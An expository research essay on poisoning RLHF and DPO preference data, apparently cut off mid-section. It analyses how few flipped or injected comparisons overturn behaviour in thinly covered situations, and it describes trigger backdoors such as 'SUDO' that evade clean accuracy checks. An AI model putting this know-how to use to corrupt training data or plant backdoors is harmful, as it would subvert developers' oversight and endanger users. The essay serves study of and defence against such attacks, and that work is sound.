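# Poisoned preference data in rarely sampled situations: how much a few corrupted comparisons can change

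## How preference data train a model, and what it means for them to be thin

Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the comparisons that developers use to teach an AI model how to behave. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the better response. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact, helpfulness and the refusal of dangerous requests. An attacker who reverses some of the labels or adds their own comparisons may push the model towards behaviour that its developers would reject. Studies of these attacks usually report their results as a share of the whole dataset. But every dataset covers some situations better than others, and a few corrupted comparisons may have more effect where there are few uncorrupted ones.

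### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a language model that has already learned to hold a conversation by imitating examples. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) targets a version in which an annotator writes a prompt, the model generates two responses, and the same annotator picks the better one by a criterion such as harmlessness.

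The developer then fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Annotators never supply scores, only choices, so the developer needs an assumption to link the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

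$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The difference $m$ is the margin. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, and a margin of 2 means that annotators should choose $y^+$ about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all comparisons in the dataset. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, puts it. Two things follow. The absolute score means nothing, since adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves all the margins as they were. And outside the coverage of the data the scores are underdetermined: many different reward models fit the same comparisons equally well and disagree about prompts that the comparisons do not reach.

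In the last stage the policy, which is the model that will eventually answer users, writes fresh responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Annotators do not label these fresh responses. Whatever the comparisons taught the reward model, rightly or wrongly, now stands in for human judgement.

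Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Under the objective above, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward shows that any policy implies one, equal to $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls this the implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the constant cancels and the developer can use the implicit reward in that loss to train the policy directly on the comparisons.

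Suppose the model already favours the better response by a margin of 2. A correct label pushes the margin up with a force of 0.12 (one minus 0.88), because the model has little left to learn from it. If the label is reversed, the same comparison pushes the margin down with a force of 0.88. The total change is 1, and it would be 1 at any other margin too. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a general version of this for DPO with log-linear policies, a simple class in which a weighted sum of features fixes the odds of each response. Reversing a label shifts the training gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the current state of the model. In this setting, the shift is therefore the same whether the dataset contains many similar comparisons or none. If scarcity helps the attacker, it must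 be because there is less other data to counteract the reversed label. In full-size neural networks the shift does depend on the state of the model, so the result is only a guide there.

### Where the comparisons come from

Paid annotators still supply part of the data. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data work platforms. Users supply another part. Visitors to the website LMArena put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for one answer, for a tie, or for neither. LMArena released 140,000 such conversations from the spring and summer of 2025 alongside *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained the reward model behind one of its open models on annotated pairs, a synthetic safety set, and a subset of these conversations.

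User feedback can reach the reward even more directly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an additional reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably sycophantic, though nobody had attacked it, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names the new signal as one of several changes that together probably caused the sycophancy.

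Some comparisons are made without a human. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published its training data, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the data from its DPO stage. In 125,000 pairs, the "better" response is the one from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "worse" response is the one from a model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover multi-turn conversations. Some developers also use a judge model during reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares every pair of responses that the policy writes to the same prompt. A corrupted comparison in the judge's training data would affect the policy through all of those judgments.

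Developers also use models to fill gaps in their data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions specialised models that generate examples for domains, languages and tasks where data are comparatively scarce. The summary covers training data in general, not comparisons specifically, but it suggests that the thinnest areas may depend most on synthetic data.

In some domains, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that marks each answer right or wrong, which leaves no preference labels to corrupt. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical training mix of two sets of mathematics problems plus instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify. Developers use this method alongside preference comparisons more than in place of them. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) runs DPO first and verifiable rewards afterwards,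 and the paper reports that reinforcement learning gained more in that order than directly after imitation. The effects of the comparisons can also outlast the later stage. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through the training on verifiable rewards. No simple rule can mark whether a model handled a dangerous or delicate request well, so comparisons remain important in the areas where mistakes are hard to check.

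### Ways to corrupt them

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts training examples to change what the finished model does. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that developers often get preference data from third parties and cannot always verify them. Researchers distinguish two basic forms of data poisoning.

In a label flip, the attacker reverses the label of a comparison already in the dataset, leaving the prompt, the responses and the size of the dataset unchanged. The attacker needs access to the labels but not to the text. Annotators who work through prompts assigned by the developer have this access, as do employees of a labelling company, intruders in the database, and whoever controls an AI judge. The attacker can only reverse comparisons that are in the dataset, which may not include the one they would most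 like to reverse.

In an injection, the attacker adds new comparisons. The obvious candidates are people who contribute text, such as annotators who write their own prompts, visitors to a voting site, users with a feedback button, and anyone who publishes an open dataset that others copy into their own. They can target a situation of their choosing, though they may not control everything. For example, Rando and Tramèr imagine a malicious annotator who writes the prompt and picks the winner, but who has to choose between two responses that the model generated and cannot label anything during the reinforcement learning stage.

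Either form can be used to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Rando and Tramèr added the trigger "SUDO" to prompts that ask for something harmful and marked the more harmful response as the better one. The attacker hopes the model will comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger and refuse the others. Planting a trigger requires control over the prompt, so a person who can only reverse labels cannot plant a backdoor unless the cue already occurs in the data. Sanderson and colleagues use the term "label flipping" more loosely, for an attack that also appends a trigger phrase to the prompt and so requires more access than reversing labels. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the final policy misbehaves. They also run prompts without the trigger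 to see whether the model still looks normal.

Poisoning does not need a trigger. An attacker might reverse the labels on a single topic without changing the prompts, and the model would then misbehave for anyone who raises that topic. People are more likely to discover this attack by accident, but the attacker doesn't need to put a secret word in the prompt to set it off.

### Three meanings of "thin"

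Most obviously, preference data are thin on a topic when the dataset holds few comparisons about it. A developer can measure this kind of thinness most easily, by sorting the prompts by subject and counting them, but the count is often a poor guide to how firmly the data constrain the model.

A dataset can also be thin because few of its comparisons vary in the relevant feature, even if many cover the topic. For example, if both responses refuse in all 5,000 comparisons about dangerous drug combinations, and one is always more polite, a model can learn about politeness from them but not about whether to refuse. Theorists define coverage by this kind of variation. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses the covariance matrix of the feature differences between compared behaviours, and its strongest assumption is that this matrix has at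 least a minimum amount of variation in every direction. Differences matter because, as we saw with the Bradley–Terry loss, preference data provide information about rewards only through differences.

Preference data can also be thin in a final sense, which is that few clean comparisons would contradict a corrupted one. Here, a clean comparison contradicts a corrupted one if a model that had learned the corrupted lesson would get the clean comparison wrong, so training on the clean comparison counteracts the corruption.

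Backdoors show how much these meanings of "thin" can differ. The dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned holds about 42,500 comparisons, collected to teach harmlessness. It has many harmful requests and many pairs in which one response is more harmful than the other. But adding the trigger word "SUDO" to a request creates a situation that no clean comparison covers, so a reward model that prefers harm only after that word makes no extra errors on the clean comparisons. The poisoned reward models kept their accuracy on clean test data even when a tenth of the training data was corrupt.

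Conversely, a topic with hardly any comparisons of its own may still be heavily constrained by other comparisons, because a reward model pools what it learns. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a toy case with $K$ responses, each compared with all the others. A model that assigns one score per response learns about each response from $K-1$ sets of comparisons. An estimator that treats every pair as a separate question learns only from the labels on that pair, and the bound on its worst error is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$. The toy case concerns responses, not topics, and how much real networks carry over from one topic to another has to be measured. But the same logic applies, so three comparisons about one rare poison may not be the only data that bear on it.

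A comparison can contradict a corrupted label about a feature only if its two responses differ in that feature. Variation alone is not enough, though, and the covariance matrix measures only variation because it contains no labels. If annotators split evenly over whether a certain request deserves an answer, the feature varies in every pair, but the labels cancel out, and as many of them agree with a corrupted label as disagree with it. In a linear model, a backdoor is just a lack of variation in the feature "harmful and triggered". A neural network isn't given a list of features in advance, so it is safer to ask directly which clean examples a model would get wrong if it learned the corrupted lesson.

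### The claim

The claim under examination is that a fixed number of corrupted comparisons changes the model's behaviour more where clean data are scarce. "Change" means the difference from a model trained on the same data without the corruption. For the reasons just given, the claim is most plausible if "scarce" means that few clean comparisons contradict the corrupted ones, though people tend to mean that there are few comparisons on the topic.

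The claim is about a fixed number of corrupted comparisons, not a fixed poisoning rate. Someone who corrupts a random 1% of a dataset will hit about 200 comparisons in a region of 20,000, but most likely none in a region of 20. Scarcity therefore protects a rare situation from random corruption, and can help only an attacker who targets that situation.

Thin regions could be easier to corrupt than dense ones, as predicted, even if three corrupted labels had no visible effect in either. The claim that any handful of labels is enough is stronger, and some evidence counts against it, at least for whole datasets. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random in a widely used preference dataset and had to swap 16% of them to halve the average margin of a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one. Random swaps are untargeted. With a trigger, Rando and Tramèr needed only 0.5% of the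 comparisons, 212 of them, to cut a reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 75% to 44%. But for the backdoor to survive into the policy, they had to corrupt around 5%, more than 2,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of injected comparisons needed to mislead the learner grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

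The other stronger claim is that the resulting harm is larger. Harm depends on how far the behaviour has moved, how often the situation arises, and how much damage the wrong behaviour does each time. Situations that are rare in training may also be rare in use, in which case a large change does little damage. But they may instead be requests where a single wrong answer is catastrophic, or ones that an attacker can bring about at will by typing the trigger. None of this can be inferred from the number of clean comparisons in the dataset.

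## How many corrupted labels overturn the majority in one kind of situation

The claim is easiest to check on a simplified reward model that scores responses in each kind of situation using only the comparisons from that kind of situation. We can then calculate exactly how many corrupted labels an attacker needs, although real reward models pool what they learn across situations.

### Counting the labels

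Take requests about one rare poison, and suppose that every comparison about it sets a refusal, A, against an answer, B. There are $n$ clean comparisons, and in a share $p$ of them the annotator preferred A. The reward model has only one number to fit here, the margin $m$ of A over B, and its loss is

$$L(m) = -n\big[\,p \log \sigma(m) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)\,\big]$$

The slope of this loss is $-n\,(p-\sigma(m))$, which is zero when $\sigma(m)=p$. The fitted margin is therefore

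$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 90% of the labels favour refusal, the margin is about 2.2, however many comparisons there are. A region with 40 comparisons gets the same margin as one with 20,000 if their labels split the same way, so a developer could not tell from the scores which region has fewer comparisons.

The number matters again once somebody corrupts the labels. The margin changes sign when A loses its majority. If the attacker flips $k$ labels from A to B, A keeps $pn-k$ labels out of $n$, which is less than half when

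$$k > \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)n$$

If the attacker instead injects $j$ comparisons that favour B, A keeps all its $pn$ labels, but out of a total of $n+j$. It loses the majority when

$$j > (2p-1)\,n$$

Overturning A's initial lead of $(2p-1)n$ labels takes twice as many injected comparisons as flipped ones. A flip moves one label from A to B, which cuts the lead by two, while an injection only adds a label for B, which cuts it by one.

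The table applies these formulas to regions in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

| Clean comparisons in the region | Share preferring A | Flips needed | Injections needed | Flips as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 17 | 33 | 0.017% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 8,001 | 16,001 | 8.0% |
| 20,000 | 55% | 1,001 | 2,001 | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 50.1% | 21 | 41 | 0.021% |

Corrupted labels can change the model's estimate even when there are too few to overturn the majority. In the region with 40 comparisons, five flips lower the estimate of how often people prefer refusal from 90% to 77.5%, and the margin from 2.20 to 1.24. In the region with 20,000, five flips lower the estimate from 90% to 89.98%. So the claim holds in this simple model, where a fixed number of corrupted labels changes the estimate 500 times as much in a region with 1/500 as many comparisons.

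A bare majority against refusal gives the model only a weak preference for answering, though. Seventeen flips leave 19 labels for refusal and 21 against, a margin of only −0.1. To make the model favour answering as strongly as it used to favour refusing, the attacker would have to flip 32 labels or inject 320. Injection takes ten times as many labels because the 36 genuine labels for refusal stay in the dataset, and the labels against refusal have to outnumber them nine to one.

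### A small share of the dataset can be a large share of one region

Suppose the attacker corrupts a share $\varepsilon$ of the whole dataset, and the region makes up a share $q$ of it. If all the corrupted comparisons fall in the region, they make up a share $\varepsilon/q$ of its labels. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.017% and $q$ is 0.04%, so the local share is 42.5%. In the region of 20,000 comparisons, the same 17 flips would be less than 0.1% of the labels. The formula also holds for injected comparisons if $q$ includes them.

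A low poisoning rate therefore does not by itself protect small regions. A developer who is confident that at most 0.1% of the 100,000 labels are corrupt, or 100 labels, can rule out an overturned majority in the region of 20,000 if 90% of its labels agree. But 100 flips could overturn the majority in any region of fewer than 250 comparisons with the same level of agreement, or in five separate regions of 40.

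All this assumes that the attacker can choose which comparisons to corrupt. An annotator who receives a random part of the dataset and reverses every label for refusal would have to handle about $1-\frac{1}{2p}$ of the dataset to overturn the majority, or 44% when $p$ is 0.9. That share is the same whether the situation is rare or common in the dataset. Scarcity does help the attacker if the developer sends all questions about poisons to one toxicologist, who would control all 40 labels while handling 0.04% of the dataset.

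### Disagreement and empty regions

As the last row of the table shows, an attacker can overturn a dense region almost as cheaply as a thin one if annotators disagree enough. But disagreement and scarcity help the attacker in different ways. One flip changes the margin by about

$$\frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

Flipping one label shifts the fitted log-odds by about $1/(np(1-p))$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $p$ is the share favoring one response. The shift is therefore larger when labels are scarce and smaller when they are evenly split. An attacker needs fewer flips in a contested region only because the majority is small, which also means the attacker gains less by overturning it. A model trained on a 50.1% majority is already close to indifferent, and after 21 flips it is still close to indifferent but slightly prefers the other response.

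When $n$ is zero, both thresholds are zero, but only injection can have an effect. A single injected comparison would determine the majority, and the formula would make the margin infinite because every label in the region would agree, though actual training stops well short of that. An attacker who can only flip labels has none to flip here. The regions most exposed to that attacker are those with only a few labels.

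### Theorems about learners that judge locally

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a version of the counting argument for classifiers, which label single examples instead of comparing pairs. They divide a dataset of $N$ examples into $k$ separate groups and assume the learner is locally dependent, meaning its prediction for a group depends only on the labels in that group. They also assume it minimizes training errors, so it predicts each group's majority label.

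The attacker takes the smallest group and adds a copy of each example in it with the label reversed. The genuine and false labels then balance exactly, so a learner using only this group's data cannot distinguish them. The smallest of $k$ groups holds at most $N/k$ of the $N$ examples, so $N/k$ injections are always enough. The attack can require far fewer injections if the groups are unequal. When the smallest group has an expected share $\alpha$ of the data, fewer than $2\alpha N$ injections suffice with high probability. Jagielski and colleagues consider 1,000 examples in five groups, the smallest with an expected share of 1%. The first bound is then 200 injections and the second is 20.

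The formula $(2p-1)n$ reaches its maximum, $n$, only if the clean labels are unanimous, so copying the whole group is necessary only in that case. In the region of 40 comparisons, four labels already favour B, so 33 injected labels are enough to overturn the majority, compared with the 40 needed to copy the whole group.

The same paper tests the attack on neural networks trained on images, film reviews and census records. The researchers grouped the examples by attributes such as age and race, or by clustering a network's internal representations of them. They then added half as many mislabelled examples as the target group already contained, the same number, or twice as many, and measured how far accuracy fell on unseen members of the group.

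In a large image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 29 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker added half as many examples as each group contained. They lost 62 points when the attacker added an equal number, while accuracy on everything else fell by about 1.3 points. Adding twice as many raised the groups' loss only to 63 points. In a classifier that guessed gender from 7,000 photographs of faces, adding an average of 38 photographs lowered accuracy on the five worst-hit groups by 38.5 points. A language model that classified film reviews was harder to corrupt. Its five worst-hit groups lost 13 points when the attacker added an equal number of examples and 30 points when the attacker added twice as many.

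The real networks changed gradually, whereas under the counting argument a purely local learner would keep its answer until the majority changed and then get the whole group wrong. Accuracy fell in some groups before the false labels outnumbered the original ones, perhaps because clusters often mix several classes and so start with a weaker majority. No group fell to zero accuracy, even when the false labels outnumbered the original ones two to one. The averages also exaggerate the typical effect, since they cover only the groups that turned out to be worst hit, and many groups had few test examples.

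The paper's results hardly differed when the researchers divided the data into 50, 100, 200 or 400 clusters. The attacker always added false examples in proportion to the cluster's size, so damaging a cluster an eighth the size took roughly an eighth as many, as the counting argument predicts. The basis for clustering mattered more than the number of clusters. In a small image classifier, the five worst-hit clusters lost 19 points when the researchers clustered the raw pixels and 33 when they clustered the network's last layer. A "kind of situation" therefore seems to be a group of inputs that the network represents as similar, which may not match the topics a developer would use to sort the prompts.

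*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem from the smallest group to any group, and from injections to flips. It measures local dependence with a parameter $\delta$, which limits how far the learner's predictions for one example can differ from its predictions across the example's group. Theorem 1 covers the case $\delta=0$, where the group alone determines the predictions. If a group has an expected share $\gamma$ of a dataset of $N$ examples, an attack with $2\gamma N$ flips makes the learner misclassify the group with probability $1-e^{-9\gamma N/5}$.

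This number of flips is far higher than necessary. The expected size of the group is $\gamma N$, so the theorem allows the attacker to flip about twice as many labels as the group contains. The proof requires only that the flips exceed half the group, and the theorem's number is large enough to do so even if the group were four times its expected size. For the region of 40 comparisons, the theorem allows 80 flips, its proof requires 21, and the counting argument requires 17, because four labels already favour B. Gupta and colleagues expect learners with a small $\delta$ to behave similarly, though the smallest groups in their experiments were hard to corrupt.

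### Changing the whole policy

If thin regions are so cheap to overturn, it may seem odd that other theorems make preference poisoning expensive. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who injects comparisons to push the trained policy towards a target policy, with success measured across all situations. The attacker knows the dataset and the training method, and can write pairs of responses that differ in any way the attack requires. For RLHF with a linear reward model and single responses, the number of injections that suffices is at most

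$$\frac{1}{\xi}\Big(\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2N\,\|\omega^\dagger\|\Big)$$

rounded up. Here $N$ is the number of clean comparisons, $\omega^\dagger$ is the set of reward parameters that produces the target policy, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. In a large dataset the second term dominates, so ten times as many clean comparisons raise the bound about tenfold. Their bound for DPO also grows in proportion to $N$.

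The counting argument gives the same pattern. An attacker who wants to reverse the majority in every region has to overcome the lead in each of them, which takes a total of about

$$\sum_i (2p_i-1)\,n_i$$

injections. If the developer doubles the dataset and every region grows with it, the total doubles. But an attacker who cares about a single region pays only one term of the sum. The region of 40 comparisons costs 33 injections in a dataset of 100,000, and it would still cost 33 in a dataset of 100 million if none of the new comparisons were relevant to it. The policy that Nika and colleagues call the target could also differ from the clean one in a single region, but their closed-form bound treats all $N$ clean comparisons as potential obstacles, so it would greatly overstate the cost.

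Nika and colleagues proved only that this linear growth is enough for an attack, although Yang and colleagues summarise it as what an attacker needs. Nika and colleagues' lower bound, which exists only for DPO, falls by one with each clean comparison, so it rules out nothing once the dataset is large enough. For a purely local learner, the counting argument shows that an attacker needs a number of corrupted labels proportional to $N$ to change every region, but nobody has shown this for reward models in general.

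Another of their bounds for RLHF is an upper limit on how many corrupted comparisons an attack needs. Its denominator contains the smallest amount of variation in the clean data, so the limit rises when the data barely cover some difference between responses. A higher limit weakens the theorem's guarantee to the attacker, but the number actually needed may stay the same or fall, so the bound isn't evidence that scarcity hinders the attacker. The bound given above doesn't contain this factor.

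Their result for an empty dataset corrects the counting argument. With no clean comparisons, the bound is still $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/\xi$, because the penalty on large parameters keeps the model near its starting point. One injected comparison may therefore be too few to determine the model's preference, even in a region with no genuine labels to contradict it.

### The smallest set of flips

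For flips there are theorems about the minimum. Yang and colleagues, who studied DPO with log-linear policies, proved that an attacker who wants to reach a target policy exactly must flip at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

labels, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean training loss at the target policy. It measures how strongly training on the clean data would push the policy away from the target.

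We can calculate this gradient when the regions are separate. Suppose the target lowers the share for A in one region from $p$ to $p'$ and changes nothing else. Ignoring any penalty on large parameters, the gradient has length $\beta d\,n\,(p-p')$, where $d$ is the distance between the features of the two responses. Each flip cancels $\beta d$ of that length, so the attacker needs $(p-p')n$ flips. Setting $p'$ to one half gives the threshold from the counting argument. The general theorem gives a lower number of flips whenever $d$ is less than 2, because it assumes every flip has the greatest possible effect.

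Outside this simple case, the attacker must find a set of flips that adds up to a particular combination of features. Yang and colleagues note that even determining whether such a set exists is computationally hard, so their lower bound assumes that one does. No such set exists in an empty region of a purely local model, because no comparison in the dataset affects the margin there.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the smallest set of flips that produces a given reward model. A reward model with fixed features depends only on the labels' total effect on those features, so two different sets of flips with the same total effect train the same model. For example, flipping 21 of the 40 labels towards B and four towards A has the same effect as flipping 17 towards B, but takes eight more flips.

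To state the bound, let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the probability of each label under the attack, and let $P\Delta$ be the part of those changes that the reward model's features can register. The minimum number of flips is then at least

$$\frac{\|P\Delta\|_2^2}{\|P\Delta\|_\infty}$$

which is the sum of the squared changes in $P\Delta$ divided by the largest one. When the regions are separate, $P$ replaces each change with the average change in its region. That leaves $n$ entries of size $p-p'$ and zeros everywhere else, so the bound is $n(p-p')^2/(p-p')$, or $(p-p')n$. For the region of 40 comparisons it comes to 16 flips to reach a tie, and one more gives B the majority.

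The theorem treats each label as a probability that the attacker can adjust continuously, and assumes the developer finds the best possible fit. Kusaka and colleagues tested how much of the reduction in flips remains in practice. They took an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make language models write longer answers, and calculated an equivalent attack meant to use fewer flips. On a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, the new attack used 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the model, though it also lengthened the answers less. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons. There was no reduction on a dataset of fewer than 4,000, because the features outnumbered the training comparisons and left no redundancy to exploit.

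An attack that flips a fixed share of the labels wastes more as the dataset grows, so these savings don't show that large datasets are easier to poison. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels in every dataset. In the largest one, that took more than 8,000 flips, and a saving of 30% still left more than 5,000.

Kusaka and colleagues also proved that, with fixed features, a richer set of features never reduces the number of corrupted labels needed to reach a given target and may increase it. This offers limited reassurance about rarely sampled situations, because the theorem compares only models that can both represent the attacker's target. A reward model with few features may be unable to treat one rare poison differently from other dangerous substances, in which case no attack could change its scores on that poison alone. A richer model that can make the distinction makes such an attack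 possible.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analysed a version of DPO that first discards the $K$ comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect. They proved an upper limit on how far $K$ flips can move the resulting policy's parameters from those of ordinary DPO trained on clean data. The limit's numerator grows roughly in proportion to $K/N$, the share of corrupted labels in the whole dataset. Its denominator contains the smallest amount of variation that the remaining comparisons show in any direction in which training can change the parameters. If the regions are separate and the compared responses differ equally in each, that smallest variation is proportional to $q$, the share of the data in the thinnest region. The limit therefore depends on $\varepsilon/q$, as the local share of corrupted labels does.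 For a given number of flips, the limit is about 500 times as large if the thinnest region holds 40 comparisons as it is if that region holds 20,000.

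## What influence functions show about the weight of one comparison

A real reward model uses the same parameters for every kind of situation, unlike the local learner in the counting argument. Reversing a label about one rare poison so also changes scores in other situations, and comparisons about other subjects counteract the change. An influence function estimates the effect of one training example on such a model without retraining it. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

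### From one example to one output

Write the total training loss as

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of parameters and $\ell_i$ is the loss on comparison $i$. The last term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large parameters. Training ends at a point $\hat\theta$ where the gradient of $L$ is zero, meaning that the pushes from all the comparisons and the penalty cancel out.

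Now give one comparison $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The cancellation has to happen at a new point $\theta_\varepsilon$, where

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_z(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Close to $\hat\theta$, the gradient of $L$ grows in proportion to the distance moved, so $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) \approx H(\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement gives

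$$\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell_z(\hat\theta)$$

Finally, choose an output $f$ to watch, such as the margin of refusal over an answer for one request. It changes by its own gradient times the movement of the parameters. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_z$$

The example's loss gradient describes how it pushes on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, and the output's gradient converts that into a change in $f$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 approximates adding a second copy of the example, and setting it to $-1$ approximates removing it. Flipping a label removes the original comparison and adds the reversed one, so its push is the reversed comparison's gradient minus the original's.

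In a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features, and a comparison affects training only through the difference $d$ between the features of its two responses. The margin is $m = \theta \cdot d$. The original label has the gradient $-(1-\sigma(m))\,d$, and a flip pushes with strength $d$ at any margin, as we saw earlier. The Hessian is

$$H = \sum_i \sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\, d_i d_i^{\top} + \lambda I$$

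Each comparison adds curvature along its own $d$, with weight $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$. This weight is 1/4 when the margin is zero and falls as the margin grows, to 0.09 when the model expects 90% of annotators to agree. The Hessian therefore measures how firmly the existing data fix each direction of the model. Scarcity can help an attacker only through $H^{-1}$. When few comparisons vary in a direction, moving the parameters along it raises the loss on only those few, so the curvature is low, its inverse is large, and the same push moves the model further than it would in a direction where thousands of comparisons vary.

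### An example with two features

Suppose the two responses in each of 10,000 comparisons differ only in whether they refuse dangerous requests in general, and the two responses in each of another 25 differ only in whether they refuse a question about one rare poison. If every difference has length 1, every comparison has weight 1/4, and the ridge penalty has strength 1, the curvature is $10{,}000/4 + 1 = 2{,}501$ along the common feature and $25/4 + 1 = 7.25$ along the rare one.

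Flipping one of the 10,000 labels lowers the margin on the common feature by 1/2,501, or 0.0004. Flipping one of the 25 labels lowers the margin on the rare feature by 1/7.25, or 0.138, about 345 times as much. Without the penalty, both shifts would match the formula $1/(np(1-p))$ from the counting argument, and their ratio would be 400, the same as the ratio of the counts.

It is more realistic to assume that refusing a question about a rare poison has a lot in common with refusing other dangerous requests. Let 99% of the squared length of each rare difference lie along the common feature and 1% along the rare one, so that $d = (\sqrt{0.99}, \sqrt{0.01})$. The Hessian becomes

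$$H \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2507.19 & 0.62 \\ 0.62 & 1.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

and one flip among the 25 now lowers their margin by $d^{\top}H^{-1}d$, which is about 0.01. The number of rare comparisons is the same as before, but the effect is 14 times smaller. The model can lower this margin by moving along the common feature, but 10,000 other comparisons hold that in place. It can also move along the rare feature, but that accounts for only a tenth of the difference's length, so the move would have to be ten times as long, and the penalty makes long moves costly.

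The overlap protects the rare comparisons only because of the penalty. With no penalty, one flip would lower their margin by $1/6.25 = 0.16$, the same as if the two features were separate, because nothing would stop the model from moving as far along the rare feature as it must to fit the flipped label. Even with a penalty of 0.01, the shift is 0.138. Similarity to well-covered topics therefore protects a rare topic only if something in training also limits how far the model can move along the small difference that remains.

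The influence of a flip also depends on the output chosen. In the example with separate features, suppose $f$ is the sum of the margins on a test set with the same mix of comparisons as the training set. A flip on the common feature lowers 10,000 margins by 1/2,501 each, a total of 4.0, while a flip on the rare feature lowers 25 margins by 1/7.25 each, a total of 3.4. An attacker who wants to damage average performance therefore gains nothing by targeting the rare feature, because the larger effect on each margin applies to proportionately fewer comparisons. For the same reason, researchers who measure influence on an average over many topics could miss a large effect on one of them.

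### Influence scores for real preference data

A modern reward model has too many parameters for anyone to compute $H^{-1}$ exactly. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model by training 42 million added parameters, for which the full Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used two sets of 15,000 comparisons about helpfulness. In one they flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won, and in the other 4.17% so that the more sycophantic response won. They then estimated how each comparison affected the loss on a validation set, a separate group of comparisons selected to be free of the bias in question (2,629 for length and 171 for sycophancy). They used the resulting scores mainly to search for the flipped labels.

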